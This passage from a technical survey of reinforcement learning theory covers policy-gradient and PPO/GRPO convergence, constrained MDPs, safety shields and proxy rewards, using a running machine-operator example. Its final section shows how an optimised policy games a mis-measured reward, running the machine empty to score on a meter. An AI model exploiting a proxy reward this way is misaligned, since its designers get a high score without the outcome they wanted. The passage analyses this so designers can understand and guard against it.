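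A learner that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate the gradient from episodes. The proof for this case uses batches large enough to keep the sampled updates close to the exact ones. For simultaneous training, the number of updates grows as $H^{10}$ and the batch size as $H^{30}$. For backward training, they grow as $H^7$ and $H^{20}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the backward bound for step 1 of the machine example is about $10^{12}$ updates with $6 \times 10^{41}$ episodes each. Klein and colleagues call these bounds irrelevant for practical use, but they prove that sampled gradients can reach the optimum without regularisation.

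### Natural gradients and regularisation

The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of the parameters. For tabular softmax policies it cancels the factors $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ and $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ that slow the ordinary gradient:

$$\pi_h^{n+1}(a \mid s) \ \propto\ \pi_h^{n}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta A_h^{n}(s,a)}.$$

A rare action with a positive advantage now recovers quickly. The performance-difference lemma gives the rate. Let $Z_h^n(s)$ be the sum that normalises the update, and let KL denote the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Taking logarithms of the update gives

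$$\sum_a \pi_h^{*}(a \mid s)\,A_h^{n}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_h^{*}\|\pi_h^{n}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_h^{*}\|\pi_h^{n+1}) + \log Z_h^{n}(s)\Big).$$

The last term, divided by $\eta$, is at most the rise in $V_h(s)$ during the update. Summing over $N$ updates, both the divergences and the rises telescope. Starting from equal probabilities,

$$J^{*} - J(\theta_N) \le \frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{H\log A}{\eta} + \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\Big).$$

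None of $S$, $c$ or $M$ appears in the bound. With $\eta = 1$, the machine needs 185 updates for a gap of 0.1. However, these updates require exact advantages in every state, and a learner that estimates the advantages from its own episodes again depends on coverage. With exact advantages, the updates also don't need to be small. As $\eta$ grows, the update approaches taking the best action under the current values, which gives an optimal policy after $H$ rounds.

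Entropy regularisation adds $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The best regularised policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q_h/\tau}$, where $Q_h$ is computed backwards from the last step. Its value without the entropy bonus is at most $\tau H\log A$ below the optimum. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy makes the probabilities proportional to the reference policy's probabilities times $e^{Q_h/\tau}$. Developers also use this penalty to limit the damage from a wrong reward.

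For one-step problems, *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) lists a stronger domination inequality under entropy regularisation, with the square root of the gap on the right-hand side. Each update multiplies the gap to the regularised optimum by at most $1 - \eta\tau p^2$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any action during training. This bound allows very slow convergence in the machine example, where keeping the bias below 0.1 requires $\tau \approx 0.029$. At step 5 the regularised optimum then spares the machine about once in a million times, so $p^2$ is about $10^{-12}$.

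The natural gradient avoids this slowdown. At the last step of the horizon, each update multiplies the error in the log-probabilities by $1-\eta\tau$, and earlier steps converge as the later ones do. For fixed $\tau$, the number of updates needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $\eta\tau = 1$ and exact values, the policy reaches the regularised optimum in $H$ updates.

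### Neural networks and PPO

A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an update that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. Gradient domination still holds in some non-tabular problems. *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (2022) proves it for linear systems with quadratic costs, but no comparable inequality is known for general networks.

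PPO estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, and takes many gradient steps on each batch of episodes. Let $w$ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old one, and $\hat A$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{w\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat A\big\},$$

so an action stops contributing once its probability has moved more than a fraction $\kappa$ in the favoured direction.

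*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses PPO's reuse of data over a finite horizon. The first step on a new batch estimates the true gradient. Later steps use outdated advantages and state frequencies, but by the performance-difference lemma, the resulting bias is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved. With a suitable number of passes over each batch, the smallest expected squared gradient during training is at most of order $1/\sqrt{B}$ after $B$ batches, plus terms for sampling noise and critic error that more training does not remove. This is convergence towards a stationary point, and the paper describes the constants as huge.

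The analysis also revealed a flaw in how PPO usually estimates advantages near the end of an episode. The estimator averages forecasts over one, two or more steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each additional step. When few steps remain, the longest available forecast also receives all the weight meant for longer ones. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and five steps left, this forecast gets 81% of the total weight, compared with 18% if the weights are rescaled. Rescaling them at the actual end of each episode made PPO learn substantially faster on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, averaged over 20 random seeds.

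In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze PPO with a critic that learns alongside the policy. After $T$ updates with a suitable schedule, their bounds on the policy's distance from stationarity and on the critic's error are of order $T^{-2/5}$. These bounds assume that the critic can represent the true values and that every relevant action keeps a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. Unless a smaller limit on the probability ratios is known, one error term in their general bound contains $1/p_{\min}^2$, which is at least $10^{10}$ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. They state that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

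### Group-relative updates for language models

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the critic with a comparison among answers. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *RePO* (2025) points out that a group gives no signal if all its rewards are equal. When 1% of answers to a hard question are correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

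When only the finished answer is rewarded, every token in it receives the same advantage. By the policy-gradient theorem, the final reward is an unbiased sample of $Q_h$ for every token. Using it therefore adds noise to the update but does not bias its direction, except through the division by the standard deviation. The noise can be severe when only a few of several thousand tokens matter. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls the shared advantage a fundamental failure of credit assignment, which seems too strong for a method that mainly adds noise.

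*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) quantifies the noise by showing that the gradient estimate is a U-statistic, a kind of average over subsets of a sample, and derives the best group size. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a variant called Dr.GRPO. This again guarantees only convergence to a stationary point.

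*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO converge to the optimum. It treats a whole answer as one action, so $H = 1$, and measures the base model by $C$, the average number of answers the model must generate to get an optimal one.

The ordinary policy gradient can converge very slowly even from a good base model. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 5%, an answer worth 0.9 with probability 65%, and a worthless one otherwise. For a small learning rate $\eta$, an update raises the score of the 0.9 answer by $0.172\eta$ and that of the best answer by only $0.018\eta$. The expected reward rises, but the probability of the best answer falls. Huang and colleagues construct a case with $C \le 6$ where this effect makes the number of updates needed exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$,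 even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the base model does not help, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The remedy is a strong penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is repeatedly reset to the latest policy. If each round solves its penalised problem exactly, this gives the natural-gradient update for $H = 1$, and the gap after $t$ rounds is at most $\log C/(\eta t)$. For a PPO variant without clipping, the total number of gradient steps grows as $C/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithms and a factor for the scale of the features. In this analysis, the penalty keeps the optimisation tractable, and clipping limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large.

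The full guarantee assumes that the policy's scores and the reward are linear in the same fixed features, but training all the weights of a language model changes those features. Treating an answer as one action also makes $C$ depend on the horizon. If the best answer requires 100 particular tokens and the base model picks each with probability 0.9, $C$ is about 38,000. The number of rounds depends on $C$ only through its logarithm, about 10.5, but the bounds on gradient steps and samples grow in proportion to $C$.

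## Adding safety limits: cost constraints and action filters

In the machine example, the policy that maximises reward alone breaks the machine in 48.8% of episodes. A designer who finds that rate too high can set a limit on the harm or filter out dangerous actions before the policy chooses. Either way, the designer first has to decide which feature of the harm to limit.

### What to limit

Let $c_h(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $X$ be the total cost of an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of limit. The table lists four of these and a limit on the tail of the distribution of $X$, which is not among the seven.

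| What to limit | Condition | What the state must also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[X] \le b$ | Nothing |
| Chance of ever reaching a bad state | $\Pr(\text{some } s_h \text{ is bad}) \le b$ | Whether a bad state has occurred |
| Cost at every step | $c_h(s_h,a_h) \le \tau$ for all $h$ | Nothing |
| Total cost in every episode | $\Pr(X \le b) = 1$ | The cost so far |
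| Tail of the total cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \le b$ | The cost so far |

Expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step, so a policy can limit it without tracking the cost already incurred. A limit on $X$ itself does not separate by step in this way. If a hospital robot may bump into furniture at most three times per episode, it has to be more careful after the third bump than after the first, so the state needs a four-valued counter of past bumps. *Saute RL* (2022) augments the state in this way for general costs and adds a very large penalty for exceeding the budget.

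Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of $X$ over the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the expectation depends only on the total cost $X$. If the state includes the cost so far, the designer can use $\max(X-\eta,0)$ as a terminal cost, solve the problem with an ordinary expected-cost limit, and then search over $\eta$.

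For example, let $X$ be the number of steps a broken machine stands idle. The policy with the highest return loses two steps with probability 0.2 and one step with probability 0.16. The mean of $X$ is 0.56, but its average over the worst tenth of episodes (CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$) is 2. Running the machine only at steps 4 and 5 lowers the mean to 0.2 and the CVaR to 1, while the return falls only from 3.64 to 3.6. For a harm that can happen at most once, CVaR gives no information beyond the probability of harm, because it equals that probability divided by $1-\alpha$, capped at 1.

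Limits on the chance of reaching a bad state are hard to handle directly, so many methods limit the expected number of visits to bad states instead. That number is never smaller than the chance of at least one visit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this substitution and notes that the two limits are not equivalent, since the substitute is stricter. In the machine example, suppose the designer wants the machine to break in at most 28% of episodes, and therefore limits the expected number of visits to the broken state to 0.28, counting the state after the last action. The best policy under this limit earns 3.44, although another policy earns 3.5 and still breaks the machine in at most 28% of episodes.

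The substitute is too strict because it adds a cost for every step that the machine stays broken. If a cost of 1 is added only at the step when the machine breaks, the expected total cost equals the probability of breakage. The rest of this section uses this one-time cost, which gives each run an expected cost of 0.2.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost under policy $\pi$. A constrained MDP asks for

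$$\max_{\pi}\ V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le b.$$

The cost is linear in the occupancies, so the linear program from the section on backward induction needs only one more inequality to enforce the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the program has no solution. The designer can check this in advance by using backward induction to minimise the cost instead of maximising the reward.

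With $x_h$ and $y_h$ as before, for running and sparing a working machine at step $h$, the 28% limit adds

$$0.2\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5) \le 0.28.$$

The solution is $y_1 = y_2 = y_3 = 1$, $x_4 = y_4 = 0.5$ and $x_5 = 0.9$. The operator spares the machine for three steps, runs it with probability 0.5 at step 4 and otherwise spares it, then runs it at step 5 if it still works. The expected return is $1.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.5$, and the machine breaks with probability $0.2 \times 1.4 = 28\%$.

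No deterministic policy does as well. Running the machine once breaks it in 20% of episodes and running it twice breaks it in 36%, so a deterministic policy can run it only once without exceeding the limit. Doing so at step 5 earns 3.4. Deterministic policies are optimal at limits of exactly 20% and 36%, where they earn 3.4 and 3.6, but a limit between the two requires a mixture.

With one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step. This follows from counting constraints in the linear program. Some optimal solution lies at a corner, where there are at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, not counting $d \ge 0$. Without the cost limit, there is one constraint for each reachable state and step, which allows one action in each. The limit adds one constraint, and so allows at most one more positive unknown. With $m$ limits, some optimal policy randomises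 in at most $m$ state-step pairs.

Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit risks a designer may not want. Once the coin has landed in favour of running at step 4, the chance of breakage in that episode is 36%. A policy can also make harm certain in a state it reaches in 1% of episodes and use only one percentage point of the limit. The risk allowed also depends on the starting distribution. If half of all episodes began with an already broken machine, a limit of 28% over all episodes would allow a breakage rate of 56% in the others, so the operator could follow the unconstrained policy.

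### The Lagrangian

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the limit into a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_1^{\pi}(\rho) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, backward induction can find the best policy by solving an ordinary decision process with rewards $r_h - \lambda c_h$. Running the machine then gives a reward of $1 - 0.2\lambda$, and sparing it still gives 0.6.

| Price $\lambda$ | Best policy at that price | Breakage | Return |
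|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Always spare | 0% | 3 |
| 1.25 to 2 | Run at step 5 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 0.3125 to 1.25 | Run at steps 4 and 5 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Below 0.3125 | Run at steps 3, 4 and 5 | 48.8% | 3.64 |

Any policy that meets the limit satisfies $V_1^{\pi}(\rho) \le L(\pi,\lambda)$, because the penalty term then adds zero or a positive amount. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every $\lambda \ge 0$. At $\lambda = 1.25$, running and sparing tie at step 4, the penalised problem has value 3.15, and the bound is $3.15 + 1.25 \times 0.28 = 3.5$. The randomised policy attains this bound, so it is optimal. Linear programming duality guarantees that some $\lambda$ always makes the bound equal to the constrained optimum.

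The multiplier also shows how much reward is gained by allowing more breakage: between limits of 20% and 36%, each extra percentage point adds 0.0125 units. A designer who instead subtracts a hand-picked penalty for breakage from the reward and uses a deterministic optimal policy will get one of the four breakage rates in the table. No choice of penalty will give 28%, because at the critical penalty the policies that break the machine in 20% and in 36% of episodes score equally well.

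### Learning, and violations that cancel

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can solve the linear program on an estimated model, with exploration bonuses that raise the rewards and lower the costs. This becomes slow for large problems, so practitioners often use primal-dual methods. These alternate between improving the policy for the rewards $r - \lambda_k c$ and adjusting the price:

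$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,\big(C(\pi_k) - b\big)\big\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy is over the cost limit and falls while it is under. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, by Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), describes a multiplicative policy update of the same form as the natural gradient. They explain that the standard method's policies oscillate around the solution, and only their average converges.

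The machine is the simplest example of this. Suppose the learner finds the exact best policy for each penalty on breaking the machine. When the penalty is just above 1.25, the learner runs the machine once and breaks it in 20% of episodes, which is under the limit, so the penalty falls below 1.25. The learner then runs the machine twice and breaks it in 36% of episodes, which is over the limit, so the penalty rises again and the learner keeps alternating between the two policies forever.

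Most earlier theoretical work measured violation by summing $C(\pi_k) - b$ over episodes, so negative terms offset positive ones. Here the terms alternate between $-0.08$ and $+0.08$, so the total never exceeds 0.08 even though every second policy breaks the limit. Much larger violations can also cancel. A hundred episodes of running the machine at every step, with a breakage rate of 67%, are offset by about 140 episodes of sparing it at every step.

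Müller and colleagues instead count only the positive parts,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big\{C(\pi_k) - b,\ 0\big\},$$

which grows by 0.04 per episode for the alternating learner. Which measure is right depends on what the limit is for. If 28% represents a repair budget for the whole factory, alternating policies use up the same budget as the randomised one, and cancellation is harmless. If each episode affects a different patient, a careful episode does not compensate the patient in a careless one.

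To stop the cycling, Müller and colleagues add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the Lagrange multiplier. The modified problem has a single solution, and the policies converge towards it. The sum of positive violations then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$. Their rate was $K^{0.93}$, which is about 380,000 at a million episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) lowered it to $\sqrt{K}$, or 1,000. Both figures leave out logarithms and other factors.

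### How many episodes a safe final policy takes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give sample sizes for two kinds of guarantee. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithms, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. This matches the lower bound for learning without any limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number is

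$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}, \qquad \zeta = \max_{\pi}\,\big(b - C(\pi)\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy. This rate also matches a known lower bound, converted from the discounted setting.

The extra factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ comes from a safety margin. To be sure of meeting the limit $b$ despite estimation errors, the learner aims for $b - \Delta$. Mixing the best policy with the safest one, with weight $\Delta/\zeta$ on the safest, lowers the cost by $\Delta$ and the return by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. Setting $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ keeps this loss of return to at most $\varepsilon/2$. The learner must then estimate costs to within about $\Delta$ rather than $\varepsilon$, and replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\zeta\varepsilon/H$ in the first formula gives the second.

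For the machine with a 28% limit, always sparing gives $\zeta = 0.28$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants ignored, the first formula gives 50,000 episodes and the second about 16 million. The first guarantee applies the same $\varepsilon$ to reward and cost. An error of 0.1 is small next to a return of 3.5, but in the cost it allows a breakage rate of up to 38%, ten points over the limit. Keeping the excess to one percentage point would take about 5 million episodes by the first formula.

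The second guarantee of zero violation applies to the policy that the algorithm returns. During learning, the algorithm can exceed the limit because it deliberately underestimates costs to explore. The returned policy is a mixture that draws one of the policies from training at random for each episode. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who draws once and keeps the result. If training had alternated between the 20% and 36% policies, that person would have an even chance of using the 36% policy in every episode.

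### Limits that hold during learning

No learner can guarantee that its first episode is safe unless it already knows something about what is safe. The usual assumption is a known baseline policy with a known upper bound $\beta$ on its cost, strictly below $b$. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) analyse a learner that tosses a weighted coin before each episode. Let $w$ be a cautious upper estimate of the cost of the policy that it wants to try. If $w > b$, the learner follows the baseline with probability

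$$\frac{w-b}{w-\beta}$$

and the new policy otherwise, which keeps the expected cost of the episode at or below $b$.

If the baseline is to always spare the machine, $\beta = 0$. Before the learner has any data on breakage, it sets $w = 1$, so it follows the baseline in 72% of episodes and tries something else in 28%. Once the data have lowered $w$ to 0.4, the baseline's share falls to 30%. If the only known baseline runs the machine at step 5, with $\beta = 0.2$, the learner can try new policies in only 10% of episodes at first. "Safe in every episode" here refers to the risk averaged over the coin toss between the baseline and a new policy, so an episode in which the learner tries a new policy can carry a much higher risk than 28%.

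The baseline's margin $d = b - \beta$ determines how fast the learner can explore. With a single fixed baseline, Zuo and Stradi bound the regret by $\sqrt{K}/d$, omitting factors of $S$, $A$ and $H$. Their improved algorithm first searches, within the limit, for a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, and then uses that policy as the baseline. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{d\,\zeta},$$

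and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. A poor baseline therefore causes a one-off loss and does not slow learning forever. The result holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) weaken the assumption in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost conservatively and still never exceed the limit. If it knows neither, their method exceeds the limit during an initial phase, but the total excess does not grow with the number of episodes. For a self-driving car, they suggest using a cautious rule-based controller as the safe policy.

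### Limits at every step

A step-wise constraint allows an action only if its expected cost is at most $\tau$, so a cost below $\tau$ at one step does not offset an excess at another. An action can meet this limit but lead to a state where every action exceeds it, so the planner has to work backwards. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, call an action safe at step $h$ if its cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it can lead to has a safe action at step $h+1$. Their algorithm requires that a safe policy exists, but does not need to be given one. It exceeds the limit while learning, by a total of at most order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$, up to logarithms.

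Such constraints can make the reward easier to learn because they remove risky branches. In the machine example, if $\tau$ is below 0.2, sparing is the only safe action, and every safe episode earns exactly 3. Zuo and colleagues prove that when safe policies have deterministic returns, regret grows only with powers of $\log K$. The learner still has to find out which actions are unsafe, and their bound has a separate term for that.

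A step-wise threshold is a poor way to express a limit on the whole episode. A threshold of 0.2 or more lets the operator run the machine at every step, and a lower one forbids running it. Limiting the average cost at each step, over all episodes, is more flexible and adds only $H$ inequalities to the linear program. Dividing the 28% equally among the five steps gives a limit of 5.6% per step. The best policy under these limits earns 3.25, because it cannot save the risk for the last two steps, when running the machine is worth most.

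### Shields with local thresholds

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the dangerous ones. It works with any policy, including one that is still learning. To build one, the designer marks some states as bad and computes the highest probability of avoiding them for the remaining steps. Let $p_{H+1}(s)$ be 1 for acceptable states, and let $p_h(s)$ be 0 for bad states at every step. For acceptable states and $h = H, \dots, 1$,

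$$p_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,p_{h+1}(s'), \qquad p_h(s) = \max_a p_h(s,a).$$

The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows an action if $p_h(s,a) \ge 1-\theta$. If no action meets this threshold, it allows the safest available action and any that are nearly as safe.

With $\theta = 0$, blocking actions one at a time is enough. If the starting state is safe and the shield blocks every action with any chance of later harm, the agent never reaches a bad state. This argument fails for any positive tolerance. Sparing the machine is safe, so $p_h(\text{working}) = 1$ at every step, and running it has $p_h = 0.8$. A shield that tolerates a 20% risk per action therefore lets the operator run the machine at all five steps and break it in 67% of episodes. Over 20 steps, it would break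 in 99%. With a tolerance below 20%, the shield never lets the operator run the machine.

The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which the shield does not enforce. It also ignores the risk the agent has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues accept both flaws because a shield that depends only on the current state is much easier to compute and store.

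### Shields with a global guarantee

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any global limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a process in which no shield can let through every safe policy and make every other policy safe. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot to one of two rooms. In each room, a careless action always causes damage and a careful one never does, and the probability of damage must not exceed 50%. A policy that is careless in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that is careless in both does not. A shield that detects a careless action in one room has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. If the shield allows carelessness in both rooms, an unsafe policy gets through, and if it blocks carelessness in either, it interferes with a safe policy.

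Heck and colleagues also describe shields that either let some unsafe policies through or interfere with some safe ones. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take, and blocks an action once the risk along the actual path exceeds the limit. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it lets some unsafe ones through. With a 28% limit, it stops an operator who runs the machine once and then tries to run it again. It does not stop an operator who tosses a fair coin at every step, because each path on its own looks acceptable. That operator breaks the machine in 41% of episodes.

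The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths and about the future. In the machine example, it blocks running the machine for the first three steps, allows it with probability up to one half at step 4, and then allows it at step 5. This lets through exactly the optimal constrained policy. But it blocks an operator who would run the machine once at step 1 and then always spare it, even though the breakage rate would be only 20%. In the paper's experiments, pessimistic shields allowed no more than classical shields with zero tolerance.

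Some shields fall between the two. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues approach such shields by going through logged decisions and adding each one to the allowed set if the worst policy that the set then permits still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, and building a permissive shield can require a very long log. The shield can also grow during operation, but only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode can let an unsafe policy through.

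A shield can avoid the compromise if the agent tells it more. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) add a risk budget $y$ to the state, equal to the overall limit at the start. With each action, the agent must also declare a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state. A bad state needs a budget of 1, and the shield allows the choice only if

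$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \le y,$$

averaged over the agent's own randomness. By induction from the last step, the chance of harm from any state is at most its budget. In the example with two rooms, the robot has to say in advance which room gets the budget for carelessness, and this is the information that an ordinary shield lacks.

If an operator starts with a risk budget of 0.28 and always runs the machine at step 4, the budget $v$ for step 5 must satisfy $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8\,v \le 0.28$, so it is at most 0.1. That allows the operator to run the machine at step 5 with probability one half. This policy breaks the machine in exactly 28% of episodes and earns 3.44. The shield also allows the optimal policy, which has a budget of 0.2 at step 5 whichever action the coin flip selects at step 4. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, when the model is exact and the shield uses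 the exact lowest achievable risk in each state, the best policy the shield allows earns as much as the best safe policy.

### Shields built from data

All of these calculations use the transition probabilities, so a shield that treats estimated probabilities as exact can fail. If 1,000 test runs happen to break the machine 180 times instead of the expected 200, a budget shield based on the 18% estimate allows a true breakage rate of 31%.

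Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for each transition probability and require the budget condition to hold for the worst values in the intervals. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, all the intervals contain the true values, and every policy the shield allows then meets the limit. After 10 breakages in 50 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 34%. The best policy the shield allows then runs the machine only at step 5, with probability 0.83, and its return is 3.33. After 200 breakages in 1,000 runs, the upper end is only 22.6% and the return is 3.46, close to the 3.5 available when the true breakage probability is known.

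The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it but earned less reward when data were scarce, and in one version of a Pacman game the smallest samples did not allow any valid shield. Each safety rate came from 15 test episodes per trained policy and three random seeds, which is too few to measure a small probability of harm. The proof is therefore better evidence for the safety limit than the experiments. The samples came from a simulator, so the experiments don't show how to collect them safely.

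In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) instead build a shield from a fixed data set. They also plan for the worst case within confidence intervals, but they apply a local threshold and disregard past risk, so a policy can use up the tolerance many times in one episode. Their 95% or 99% confidence applies to the risk of each action, assuming safe behaviour afterwards. On four benchmarks, the shield usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, most clearly when data were scarce.

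Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns, which creates a conflict between caution and exploration. If the interval for an action's risk runs from 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. With no data on running the machine, the risk that a run breaks it could be as high as 100%, so a robust local shield blocks every run and never obtains the data that would change the estimate. An optimistic shield allows runs and collects the data, but the risk may turn out to be above the tolerance.

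A global budget with randomised actions still allows some runs, even if the operator must assume that every run breaks the machine. A budget of 0.28 permits running it at step 5 with probability 0.28, the same share that the weighted coin gave to new policies. About 180 episodes would then supply 50 runs and actually break about 10 machines, keeping the breakage rate below 6% per episode. The limit still covers only the harms that the designer has marked as costs or bad states, and a wrongly specified cost fails in the same way as a wrong reward.

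## When the reward is learned or wrong

The guarantees so far all apply to the reward written into the model. Designers usually care about something harder to measure, so they train on a proxy reward such as a meter reading, a formula or a second model fitted to people's judgements. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, and let $V^{\pi}(r)$ and $V^{\pi}(\hat r)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under $r$ and $\hat r$.

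### Errors everywhere and errors on average

Suppose the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every state, action and step. Then no policy's two returns differ by more than $H\varepsilon$. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat r$. The loss from optimising the proxy is

$$V^{\pi^{*}}(r) - V^{\hat\pi}(r) = \big[V^{\pi^{*}}(r) - V^{\pi^{*}}(\hat r)\big] + \big[V^{\pi^{*}}(\hat r) - V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\big] + \big[V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r) - V^{\hat\pi}(r)\big] \le 2H\varepsilon.$$

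The first and last brackets are each at most $H\varepsilon$, and the middle one cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the proxy. If training finds a policy whose proxy return is within $\varepsilon'$ of the best, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon' + 2H\varepsilon$, so an earlier PAC guarantee still holds, but with a wider margin. Similarly, if a policy meets a limit on a mismeasured cost, its true cost can exceed that limit by up to $H\varepsilon$.

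In the machine example, suppose the true reward is 0.9 for running and 0.7 for sparing, while the proxy still assigns 1 and 0.6. The bound allows a loss of up to 1. The best policy for the proxy spares the machine twice and then runs it. Under the true reward, this policy has a return of 3.596, compared with 3.72 for the best policy. The loss is only 0.124 because the error changes the best action at one step.

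A proxy learned from data rarely has a small error everywhere. Suppose a meter on the machine supplies the proxy, and the operator has a third option, running the machine empty. An empty run makes nothing and never breaks the machine, but the meter records 1. While the machine works, the logged operators run it 49% of the time, spare it 50% and run it empty 1%. Empty runs make up 0.8% of all recorded steps, so the meter's average error is about 0.008 per step.

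The best policy for the meter runs the machine empty at all five steps. Its metered return is 5 and its true return is 0, a loss of 3.64 against the best policy for the true reward. The meter's average error per step rises from 0.008 in the logs to 1 under this policy. This is the coverage problem from the section on recorded data, applied to rewards instead of transitions. If the operators had never run the machine empty, the average error in the logs would have been zero, and the loss would have been the same.

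### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two episodes is better than to score either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, fits a reward to such comparisons and then optimises a policy for it. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If $G(\tau)$ is the true return of episode $\tau$, the evaluator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

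$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau) - G(\tau'))}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the evaluator notices a difference. With $\beta = 1$, an episode worth 2 more than its rival wins 88% of the time.

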